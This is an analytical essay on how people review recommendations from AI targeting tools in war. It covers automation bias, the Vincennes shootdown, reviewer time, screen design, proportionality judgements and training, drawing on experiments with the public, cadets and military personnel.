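Accepting the machine's answer saves effort and can spare the reviewer some guilt. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people find a terrible outcome easier to bear because they can share responsibility with a system. The ICRC says over-reliance is especially likely when the output matches what the reviewer already expected. At Barisha, for instance, troops who had just been in a firefight may have expected another threat.

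People may also reject a machine's advice because they trust their own eyes more than an opaque program, or because they feel that a decision to kill is too serious to base on a program's advice. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* rejected their system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot the airliner down.

The largest experiment on this question in a military setting tested members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

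After answering, participants in eight of the nine conditions received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether that adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it, and whether the advice was correct. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

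Participants switched their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This includes rounds in which the advice agreed with their first answer, so they must have switched more often when it disagreed. They switched more in harder rounds, and slightly less if they had done well in practice. Among well-tested advisers, people were most likely to follow a human, but among those still in testing, they were more likely to follow the AI.

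Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge about it. Their most important result for anyone choosing reviewers is their estimate of how often people at each level would switch their answer after advice from an algorithm.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
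| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI were the most willing to change their answers, and those with the most background were generally the least. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this explanation, beginners know enough to be impressed by the algorithm but not enough to recognise when it might fail.

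The differences are modest, and switching was not necessarily a mistake. Half of the advice conditions gave correct advice, so someone who switched might have been correcting an error, and the curve does not separate good switches from bad ones. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The experiment compared people who already differed, so it does not show that a novice would rely on AI more after an hour's lecture about it. But it is a good reason not to assume that someone who uses a chatbot at home will be a careful reviewer. A later version of the experiment found that West Point cadets were better calibrated than young members of the public.

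### What happens when soldiers make the decision

Soldiers may respond differently from the public, and two experiments suggest that they can be quite resistant to a machine's advice. *Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) used a close replica of a real targeting tool. Its participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the tool. The gap was widest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

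Dobos and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets, who watched short films as if through the sight of a remotely controlled gun. The films showed someone holding an object, such as a rifle or a camera, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those an AI detector would produce, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

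Wrong labels did not mislead the cadets, which is reassuring, but correct ones did not help them either, although they needed help. In one set of films, they made the right decision less often when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle, and the wrong decision about someone with a camera was to shoot. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

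These findings seem to conflict with the accounts of some Israeli officers, who described approving targets in Gaza after checks lasting seconds. Shereshevsky is right that much of the legal debate assumes automation bias without testing for it. But the Israeli experiment measured how individuals respond to a source of information. An officer in a war may also have superiors demanding more targets and an instruction to accept the tool's list. Such an officer could distrust the tool and still approve everything it recommends. The experiment did not include that pressure, so it cannot rule this out. Shereshevsky presents it as a single study with clear limitations.

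Participants in the Israeli study approved fewer strikes when the information came from a machine. That could be sensible if they were less able to check it, so the result is also not direct evidence of bad judgement. But civilians would be in danger if the same participants also ignored a machine's warning that a building was full of people.

### Why a reliable tool can be harder to check

Senior officers say they trust an AI tool more when it is more precise. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer rated their trust in several versions of the technology, which varied at random in nine ways, including its purpose, its precision, the number of civilian casualties and how much control humans kept. This design, called a conjoint experiment,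 shows how much each feature affects trust when several change at once.

The officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise tools, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence or protecting forces than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control. Lushenko concludes that officers do not simply defer to machines. But the experiment measured attitudes towards imaginary tools and did not test whether the officers would notice a wrong recommendation. The officers may also have less influence on a particular strike than the junior analysts who review the output every day.

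It is reasonable to trust a more accurate tool more, unless that trust leads reviewers to check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research survey by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is sometimes called the accuracy paradox. A reviewer who has confirmed 200 correct recommendations in a row has learned that checking rarely changes anything, and may barely look at the next one.

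The comparison was with an aid of varying accuracy, so the finding may have as much to do with consistency as with accuracy. Even when reviewers catch a smaller share of a better tool's errors, fewer errors can get through overall, as in the invented example below. The finding therefore does not mean that armed forces should prefer worse tools.

| For every 1,000 recommendations | Older tool | Better tool |
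|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 | 12 |

The better tool makes one-fifth as many errors, but mistaken approvals fall by only two-fifths. If reviewers stopped checking entirely, all 20 errors would pass, and there would be no fewer mistaken approvals than with the older tool. A commander should therefore test what reviewers miss before using a new version's greater accuracy as a reason to cut review time.

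### How much time a reviewer has

Reviewers need time to check a recommendation. US forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign and about 6,000 in the first ten days, according to Bateman and Manson. Manson told Hendrix that Central Command has said AI sometimes shortens processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. This applies to parts of the targeting process and does not mean that anyone approved a strike within seconds. The opinion piece *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in the campaign.

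Review also depends on staffing. In the Army comparison mentioned earlier, 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000, and Kahn and colleagues report that units using Maven cut the time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Equal output does not mean that the smaller team caught as many mistakes. Many of the 2,000 were presumably not reviewers, but some of those the software replaced may have noticed problems while doing other jobs, such as copying coordinates or comparing photographs.

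Suppose 20 reviewers had to check 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If they all worked round the clock, they would have 28,800 minutes between them, or about 29 person-minutes per target. The number 20 is an assumption, not a count of the staff who worked on Iran. The time per target falls quickly under more realistic conditions.

| Conditions | Minutes each reviewer has per target or recommendation |
|---|---|
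| All 20 work for 24 hours without a break | 29 |
| They work 12-hour shifts, so ten are on duty at a time | 14 |
| In addition, two people check each target separately | 7 |
| In addition, the force reviews two recommendations for every one it strikes | 4 |

A reviewer might be able to confirm in four minutes that an isolated missile launcher has not moved, but checking a building in a town takes longer because the reviewer has to trace the sources, look for schools nearby and study recent images.

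Preparation can change the result just as much. Suppose reviewers had thoroughly checked 900 of the 1,000 targets before the war and needed only five minutes per target to confirm that nothing had changed. Ten people on duty would spend 4,500 of their 14,400 available minutes on these checks, leaving 99 person-minutes for each of the remaining 100 targets. A high number of strikes on the first day therefore does not prove that the review was careless. An inspector needs to know how many targets were new, when someone last checked the others and how many qualified people were on duty. Averages can also hide rushed reviews, because a force may spend two hours on one difficult target and then approve 30 in a few minutes before a deadline.

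### Whether speed leaves more time for checking

Supporters of these tools argue that faster software gives people more time for important decisions. If a program finds the relevant images in two minutes instead of two hours, the analyst can spend the rest of the time studying them.

Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, think this oversimplifies how targeting works. They argue that people need time throughout the process, not just before the final approval, because it lets them see and understand more and develop more options. Software cannot speed up watching who comes and goes around a target. If children arrive at a building every morning at eight, no program can observe this during the night. After the 2021 Kabul strike on an aid worker's car, the head of Central Command said, "We did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Old video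 of the city would not have shown how people were behaving during the Taliban takeover and the evacuation.

Stewart and Hinds also argue that planners learn from the work of making a plan. A planner who has compared several ways to attack a command post knows why the team rejected the one that would endanger the market next door, while someone who receives only the finished recommendation may not know that the market was at risk. Extra time can also let a force warn civilians, bring in a different weapon or decide not to attack, and gives civilians a chance to take shelter or leave.

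Software can search a no-strike list or gather old photographs faster without reducing what the reviewer learns, but it can't speed up observation and may weaken deliberation. Suppose that reviewing a target takes two hours of searching, one hour of observation and one hour of discussion, and software cuts the search to ten minutes. The commander's orders then determine whether the force strikes after two hours and ten minutes or still takes four hours and observes the target for nearly three of them.

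As with the duty to verify a target, the case for speed is strongest when a threat is immediate, as it seemed to the troops at Barisha, and weakest when the target is a fixed building. An order to approve both kinds of strike within the same few minutes would rush the review of the building for no good reason.

*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that judgement can become a formality when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not attack everything. In an article with Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that AI can erode this restraint by supplying far more lawful targets, which could happen even if every recommendation were correct. One remedy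 they consider is to presume that a strike using such a tool is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, but it implies that reviewers should be able to recommend leaving a lawful target alone. If the review form covers only whether a strike is lawful, they may not consider whether it is worth carrying out.

### How to tell when review has become a formality

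A force can require human approval for every strike without getting much human judgement. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a person is not exercising meaningful independent judgement if they see only the final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and have only seconds to decide. An inspector can look for signs of this in the records, although most of the signs also have innocent explanations.

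| Sign in the records | Possible innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve almost everything | The tool is accurate, or colleagues have already removed weak cases | Ask independent analysts to re-examine a random sample |
| Reviewers approve targets without opening the source files | They read the sources in another program | Compare the logs of both programs |
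| Approval comes before anyone could have watched the video | The reviewer had watched it earlier | Look for an earlier visit to the file |
| Difficult and easy cases take the same time | A fixed procedure covers both | Compare cases in which sources conflict with cases in which they agree |
| Different files give identical reasons | Staff use a template | See whether the reasons mention anything specific to the target |

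An approval rate means little without the tool's error rate. Suppose reviewers approve 990 of 1,000 recommendations, and independent analysts estimate from a random sample that 70 of the 1,000 were wrong. Even if all ten rejections were justified, the reviewers approved about 60 wrong recommendations. If the analysts had estimated only ten errors, the reviewers could have reached the same 99 per cent approval rate without making a mistake.

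A force can test its reviewers more directly by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to a training queue, or to a live queue with a reliable block on any resulting strike. For example, it could include a recommendation to strike a warehouse that recent photographs show has become a clinic. The share of these errors that reviewers catch is better evidence of how careful they are than their own account. The test should also include some correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

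A quota for rejections would not solve the problem. Reviewers could meet it by refusing a few easy cases at random, just as they could satisfy a rule about opening source files by clicking on each one without reading it. Reading the reasons for a sample of refusals and tracking what happened to those targets is more useful. If a refused target returns an hour later with no new evidence and a different reviewer approves it, the first reviewer had no real power to stop the strike.

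## Designing what the operator sees

A reviewer with only a few minutes for each target will mostly use what is already on the screen. Designers therefore influence the review by deciding what appears there, in what order, and how much work it takes to see the rest.

### What happened on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship used the Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and weapons. People often cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian but the crew rejected this output. The idea that the crew failed and the machine did not dates from the first leaks from the inquiry, which Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported.

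According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew could not have rejected such an identification, contrary to the common version. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to work that out from several pieces of data, which the investigators later compared with the ship's tapes and the crew's testimony.

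| | What the system recorded | What the displays showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | Only Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use | A separate indicator briefly showed Mode II, which Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use | An Iranian F-14 |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | Small read-outs showed it rising; the large screens could not show current altitude | Falling, in the last half-minute before the decision to fire |
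| Route | About 3 nautical miles from the centre of an air corridor 20 miles wide | The large screens could show the corridor if an operator drew it in | Off its route and moving into position to attack |

The F-14 label came from a real signal that the crew attached to the wrong aircraft. An operator had pointed the separate indicator at the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters and airliners shared. The indicator did not follow the airliner automatically after take-off, so the operator had to keep adjusting its range by hand. The investigators thought it plausible that the signal came from a military aircraft on the ground and reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* treats this explanation as established.

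The crew then labelled the aircraft an F-14 in the system. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that this formed a "positive, authoritative identification", although it rested on one operator's reading. When Aegis picked up the Mode III signal, the officer coordinating air defence kept the F-14 label because Iranian military aircraft were known to use both modes. According to Naval History and Heritage Command, that officer also had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the airliner was 27 minutes late.

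The altitude reports are harder to explain. One crew member repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, while the read-out at the same console showed it climbing. Medical specialists advising the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people convinced an attack is coming may misperceive information that does not fit. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the read-out in front of him. The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats and had his own display set to follow them. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes when he decided to fire.

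The common claim is partly right about the altitude, because the correct figure was available and the crew reported the opposite. But the investigation does not show that anyone read the correct figure and consciously overruled it. The mistake over the identity signal looks more like relying too much on a machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system's cue without consulting readily accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they follow the cue despite knowing of that evidence. The crew's acceptance of the F-14 signal resembles the weak form.

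Crowe found that Aegis had worked as designed but still recommended changing its displays. He wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest, so that commanders would not have to keep looking from one display to another.

This might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because a climbing aircraft could also have attacked, and without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile". The investigators could not extract data from the system that ran the large screens, so the tapes do not show exactly what the captain was looking at. Still, the word "ascending" beside the aircraft's symbol would have given several people a chance to notice that the spoken reports were wrong.

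### Whether the operator or the machine judges first

More recent evidence on displays comes mainly from experiments. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 of them, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that designers should get people to check a machine's answer independently, and that explaining the answer is often not enough. Most of the experiments were not about war, and the largest group tested medical decisions. Six involved defence tasks. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification study had 9,000 participants, and the other five had 417 in total.

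The reviewed studies show that a wrong answer can strongly influence someone who sees it at the start. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested score. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to assess a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

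Letting people judge before they see the AI's answer also has drawbacks. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) tested both orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall, though it also made wrong answers more influential. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their initial view, and they could become complacent when the AI agreed with them. A crew convinced that it is facing a fighter might well make the same mistakes.

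In the studies by Horowitz and Kahn and by Kahn and colleagues, participants identified the aircraft before they received any advice. Many targeting tools instead put a box and a label on the video before the operator has looked at it, so the good results of the West Point cadets may not carry over to those tools.

Software has to screen the video first when there are thousands of hours of it, but it can hide its label for each clip it selects until the operator has written down what the clip shows. Operators would still know that the software had found something, so designers could mix in clips it had not flagged. Writing the description first might add a few seconds when the clip shows a truck on an open road.

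Cao and colleagues (2023) varied how long 40 participants could look at a task before seeing the AI's suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. With less time to decide, participants stayed closer to the suggestion, while a longer first look made them trust their own judgement more. The effect was weaker in a spatial-reasoning task than when participants estimated a count. A force that asks operators to judge first but gives them no time to compare their answer with the AI's would lose some of the benefit of judging first.

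Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to ask for the AI's suggestion, decide before seeing it, or wait for it. Others received it straight away with an explanation or a measure of uncertainty. When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with either kind of design. When it was wrong, they relied on it less if they had to ask, decide first or wait.

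Participants performed better with those designs but trusted them less, liked them less and found them more demanding. If an armed force chooses the interface its operators prefer, they could therefore catch fewer mistakes.

### Explanations, scores and doubt

An explanation can make a recommendation more convincing without making it easier to check. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which coloured maps showed the parts of a mammogram that had influenced the AI. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the maps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

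In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues found that explaining the AI's advice failed to curb automation bias in both a game and a mock radiology exercise, and occasionally made it worse, yet people's answers were often more accurate. The invented numbers below show how both can happen with a tool that is right 90 times in 100.

| For every 100 recommendations | Without explanations | With explanations |
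|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Right decisions in total | 78 | 84 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 | 7 |

If the recommendations were targets, the explanations would lead operators to approve nearly twice as many mistaken ones, yet a developer could still truthfully report that explanations made operators more accurate overall. Anyone reading a test report should therefore ask for separate results on wrong recommendations.

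Explanations seem to work better when people can use them to check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer to a hard maze easier to check. For a targeting tool, this suggests showing evidence about the site itself. An operator who reads "last observed on 14 June, from this clip" can open the clip and examine it, whereas "the roof shape matches a barracks" only explains what the model responded to.

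Three experiments from 2025 bring this closer to military work, though none of them involved strikes:

- **Gegoff and colleagues** had 142 people manage simulated uncrewed vehicles, and examined whether showing a tool's reasoning helps differently when the tool also recommends a decision. Romeo and Conti cite the study as support for giving people useful information beyond the recommendation, which can reduce over-reliance.
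- **Tatasciore and Loft** had 160 undergraduates run missions with similar vehicles and a tool that showed its reasoning. Some received feedback intended to bring their trust into line with the tool's accuracy. It did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.
- **Alami and colleagues** had 30 people control simulated drones with alerts, a basic explanation and automatic rerouting. Their work suggests that people may rely heavily on a tool to save mental effort, even if they do not trust it too much.

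The third explanation matters most for a busy targeting cell. If operators rely too heavily on a tool because they are overloaded, giving them more text about how it produces its results could make them rely on it even more.

A single score is quick to read but can discourage people from looking further. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people to select job candidates using an AI dashboard. People checked less when they saw one overall matching score than when they saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse. Operators may also check less when a targeting screen merges several judgements into one score.

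Showing operators how uncertain the tool is helps, but it is weak protection by itself. Gaube and colleagues (2021) suspected that less expert doctors over-trusted an AI partly because its advice carried no sign of uncertainty. In Buçinca's experiment, however, designs that made people think did better than one that simply displayed uncertainty. The uncertainty figure should also come from conditions like those the operator faces. "Right in 12 of 20 tests in this district" is more informative to an operator than "confidence: 0.93" from a test range in another country.

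### Dates, contrary evidence and civilians

For a site like the clinic that a database still listed as a barracks, the screen should show beside the label when the site was last actually observed, as well as when the entry was last updated. After the Minab strike, the military changed Maven to flag inconsistencies, but a flag helps only if the operator can see which sources conflict.

Contrary evidence is most useful when the operator and the machine agree. In experiments, 124 police officers and 114 people assessing mental-health cases mainly accepted advice that matched their own judgement. Romeo and Conti note that the researchers saw this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Asking operators to judge before they see the tool's advice would not expose a mistake that they and the tool both make. The screen would have to show evidence against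 a strike even when they agree, such as a recent photograph of children in the yard.

An interface can also show similar past cases instead of a verdict. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 orthopaedic specialists earlier cases that resembled the X-ray in front of them, including some that contradicted their first impression. A targeting tool could similarly show a confirmed barracks beside a building that looked the same from above but turned out to be a school.

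Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies how people and machines work together in armed forces, suggests that a system could present several courses of action, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, instead of only the answer with the highest probability (reported in Woodcock 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). This is meant to make users more critical. The explanations have to be short, because too much information would defeat that purpose. For a strike, the options should also include waiting and not attacking.

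How the screen shows civilians is a separate design choice, and there is less experimental evidence about it. The most relevant evidence is from Matzen and colleagues (2024), who ran five studies in which people searched images with a machine's help. Participants found it harder to notice an object the machine had missed than to spot a false alarm. If a targeting tool outlines every civilian it detects, the operator may therefore overlook a child without an outline. The screen also needs to show "no civilians detected" differently from "the camera cannot see inside this building".

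Colours and percentages can also obscure how many people may be present. In Gaza, a green light reportedly marked buildings in districts that most residents were thought to have left. An operator shown "about 40 people, possibly 15 to 90" would have found it much harder to assume that a building marked green was empty.

Designers must also choose a label for anything that nobody has identified. The *Vincennes* crew used the category "unidentified assumed hostile". That may make sense for a ship that has minutes to defend itself, but on a map of a town it would prejudge whether someone is a fighter. The law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, so an unknown person should not appear as a suspected fighter by default.

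### How many alerts, and how much effort

Operators may stop investigating alerts about civilians if most are false, so a system that catches more cases is not necessarily safer. In a hypothetical example, planners propose 1,000 strikes, and in 20 cases there are civilians nearby whom they do not know about.

| | Sensitive alert | Selective alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 18 | 14 |
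| False alarms | 180 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 41% |
| Share of alerts that operators investigate properly | 30% | 90% |
| Real problems found | 5 | 13 |

The selective alert misses six of the 20 cases but leads operators to more than twice as many of the rest. This result depends on the share of alerts that operators properly investigate (fourth row). If they properly investigated more than 70 per cent of the sensitive alerts, the sensitive version would protect more civilians. A force can measure this share from its own records before it decides how many alerts to show. Even a well-chosen alert achieves little if people routinely dismiss it, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

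The effort needed to approve or reject a target is easier to inspect. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification, a tired operator has a reason to approve. The reviewed experiments did not test this imbalance in targeting, but their results on making people ask, decide or wait suggest that a little effort can change behaviour. A better interface would require the operator to open the latest image and record what it shows before approving, but let them reject or return the target with one click and add the reason afterwards.

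An extra step that takes one minute for each of 1,000 targets adds nearly 17 hours of staff time, and operators can learn to click through any step without thinking. Operators should not need extra effort to find the evidence itself, as they did on the *Vincennes*, where officers had to look away from the main screens to find the altitude. Reminders of responsibility are not a good substitute for extra steps. In Kupfer's experiment, telling people that the system could make mistakes led them to check more, but emphasising that they were responsible had no significant effect.

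### Whether a better screen can protect legal judgement

Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that the tools can change how people judge proportionality as well as inform that judgement, a possibility these remedies leave out. Judging proportionality means comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Software can put a number on part of this comparison, such as expected deaths. Dorsey worries that people will then give too little weight to whatever the number leaves out.

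Dorsey's example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a fixed limit on expected civilian deaths that US forces used. Suppose a screen shows "expected deaths: 12; limit: 20". Under the law, the commander must judge whether 12 deaths would be excessive for this particular target, but the screen encourages the commander to check whether 12 is less than 20. People also tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so the commander may adjust the estimate only a little even if new information suggests that it is far too low.

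Marta Bo, who has worked on the argument with Dorsey, shares Woodcock's concern that these systems can displace human legal reasoning. Woodcock also emphasises how a system arranges choices. A commander who is given three ways to strike a building has to think of the option of leaving it alone. At the panel Woodcock summarised, the lawyer Klaudia Klonowska said it becomes "impossible to discern and separate the influences of machines and humans" in such decisions. If she is right, there may be no clear answer to whether the human or the machine decided.

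This is a serious objection because the effect could spread beyond individual strikes. The legal test depends on what a reasonable commander would have done, and commanders learn what is reasonable partly from their training and from one another. If a generation of them learns to judge harm by comparing an estimate with a limit, they may come to mistake that comparison for the law, and improving the font, the colours or the confidence score would not correct the mistake.

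A defender of better design can point to CNA's finding that in most of the incidents it studied, the attacker had foreseen no civilian harm. Those attackers were in effect using an estimate of zero, so even a rough figure of 12 would have been an improvement. Numerical limits are also older than current AI tools, and Dorsey accepts that the trend did not begin with AI and that the tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

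Design can also address some specific worries. The screen could show the casualty estimate as a range, describe who is likely to be in the building, and leave out any overall score for proportionality. It could also prompt the commander to write down the expected military advantage before the estimate appears. Van Diggelen similarly argues that a system may calculate safety or the chance of success, but people should make the decisions about values.

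This reply is persuasive for facts such as an aircraft's altitude or the date of a photograph, because a better display can bring the operator closer to the correct answer. It is less convincing for proportionality. A range is still numerical, and designers will find it easier to display expected deaths than the effect on a town of losing its only clinic. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to improve how screens show facts and to keep automated verdicts on proportionality off them.

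In the Israeli experiment described earlier, a machine's involvement did not make military personnel more willing to accept civilian harm, which is a little evidence against the objection. But the experiment compared sources of information and did not test ways of displaying an estimate.

A more direct test would give experienced commanders and legal advisers the same strike files but randomly assign them different screens. One group would see only a written description, a second would also see a single casualty estimate, a third would see that estimate beside a limit, and a fourth would record its own judgement before seeing a range of estimates. Researchers could then change a fact that doesn't affect the predicted deaths, such as whether the damaged building is the district's only clinic. If design can solve the problem, the fourth group should respond to the clinic about as strongly as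 the first. If Dorsey, Bo and Woodcock are right, every group that saw a number should respond less strongly than the first, and officers who have used such a tool for months should keep judging that way after researchers remove the number.

Armed forces may already have useful evidence in their strike records. If the limit is 20 and many approved strikes have estimates of 18 or 19 while almost none have 21 or 22, the limit is probably influencing decisions. That could be good for civilians if planners got below the limit by choosing a smaller weapon or waiting until night. An investigator would need to compare earlier versions of each plan to see whether the planners had changed the attack or only the estimate.

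## Training the people who use the tool

A screen can show that nobody has observed a building since 2019, but operators have to understand why that matters. Good training teaches them to match their trust in the tool to its reliability for a particular kind of target in a particular place. It also teaches them when their tool fails, for example when snow covers the ground or aid vehicles travel in convoy. And it maintains their own ability to judge targets, because someone who can't tell a barracks from a school in a photograph won't notice when the software confuses the two.

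A general course on AI covers little of this. A highly skilled image analyst with twenty years' experience may not know that the latest version of the software does badly in snow. The engineer who wrote that version may know its weaknesses but be unable to read the images.

### How West Point cadets compared with the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point the aircraft-identification test that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to the public in nine countries. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

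Participants judged each aircraft by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they could change their answer after receiving advice, which was wrong about half the time. The researchers measured over-reliance using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public | Share of what |
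|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% (20 rounds) | 9.0% (143 rounds) | 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, with right and wrong advice combined |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only rounds in which the AI was wrong (870 for both groups together) |
| Did not follow the AI's correct advice | 44.4% (229 rounds) | 45.1% (718 rounds) | The same 516 and 1,592 rounds as in the first row |

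The percentages in the first row are about half those in the second because the first row includes rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The second row is more useful to a commander because it estimates how often a wrong recommendation misleads someone. This happens about one time in twelve for cadets and more than one in six for the public. The adjustment accounts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The estimates are uncertain, but the ranges do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public).

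The third row shows what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. They conclude that whatever helped cadets resist bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

However, the figure is hard to interpret. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer. There should have been about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, because each of the 702 members of the public played five easier rounds and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions. The actual total of 1,592 is so close that it probably includes rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. Someone who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed may therefore count as rejecting good advice. That would explain why both rates are near 50 per cent, the most they could be if half the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues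 acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Another result is closer to a test of calibrated trust. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had gone through extensive testing as when it was still in testing, but the adviser's testing status made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to a tool's test record is a good habit, but it could not have helped anyone in this experiment because the researchers made the well-tested advisers wrong as often as the others.

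### Why the experiment does not isolate the effect of training

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. They did not assign some cadets to take a course and others to take none, and the two groups they compared differed in many other ways.

The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The researchers argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. This argument is less convincing for a comparison group of young, university-educated people, who are among the most likely to have started using chatbots in those three years.

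The practice scores are a bigger problem. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public got 52 per cent, when guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50 per cent. These rounds had no time limit and nothing hid the aircraft, so many members of the public may not have understood the task or may not have been trying. People who are guessing lose little by taking the AI's answer instead. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

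West Point also selects its cadets. The cadet sample was 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample, and the cadets had a stronger background in AI before the test began. Even if something at West Point caused the difference, it might have been basic military training rather than teaching about AI.

The cadets were not yet officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests of non-commissioned officers and of mid- and late-career officers. Their experiment could not test what people do when a tool gives no warning, as when a clinic is missing from the no-strike list. It also did not examine the effect of an organisation telling its people to trust the tool, which can matter more than individual psychology.

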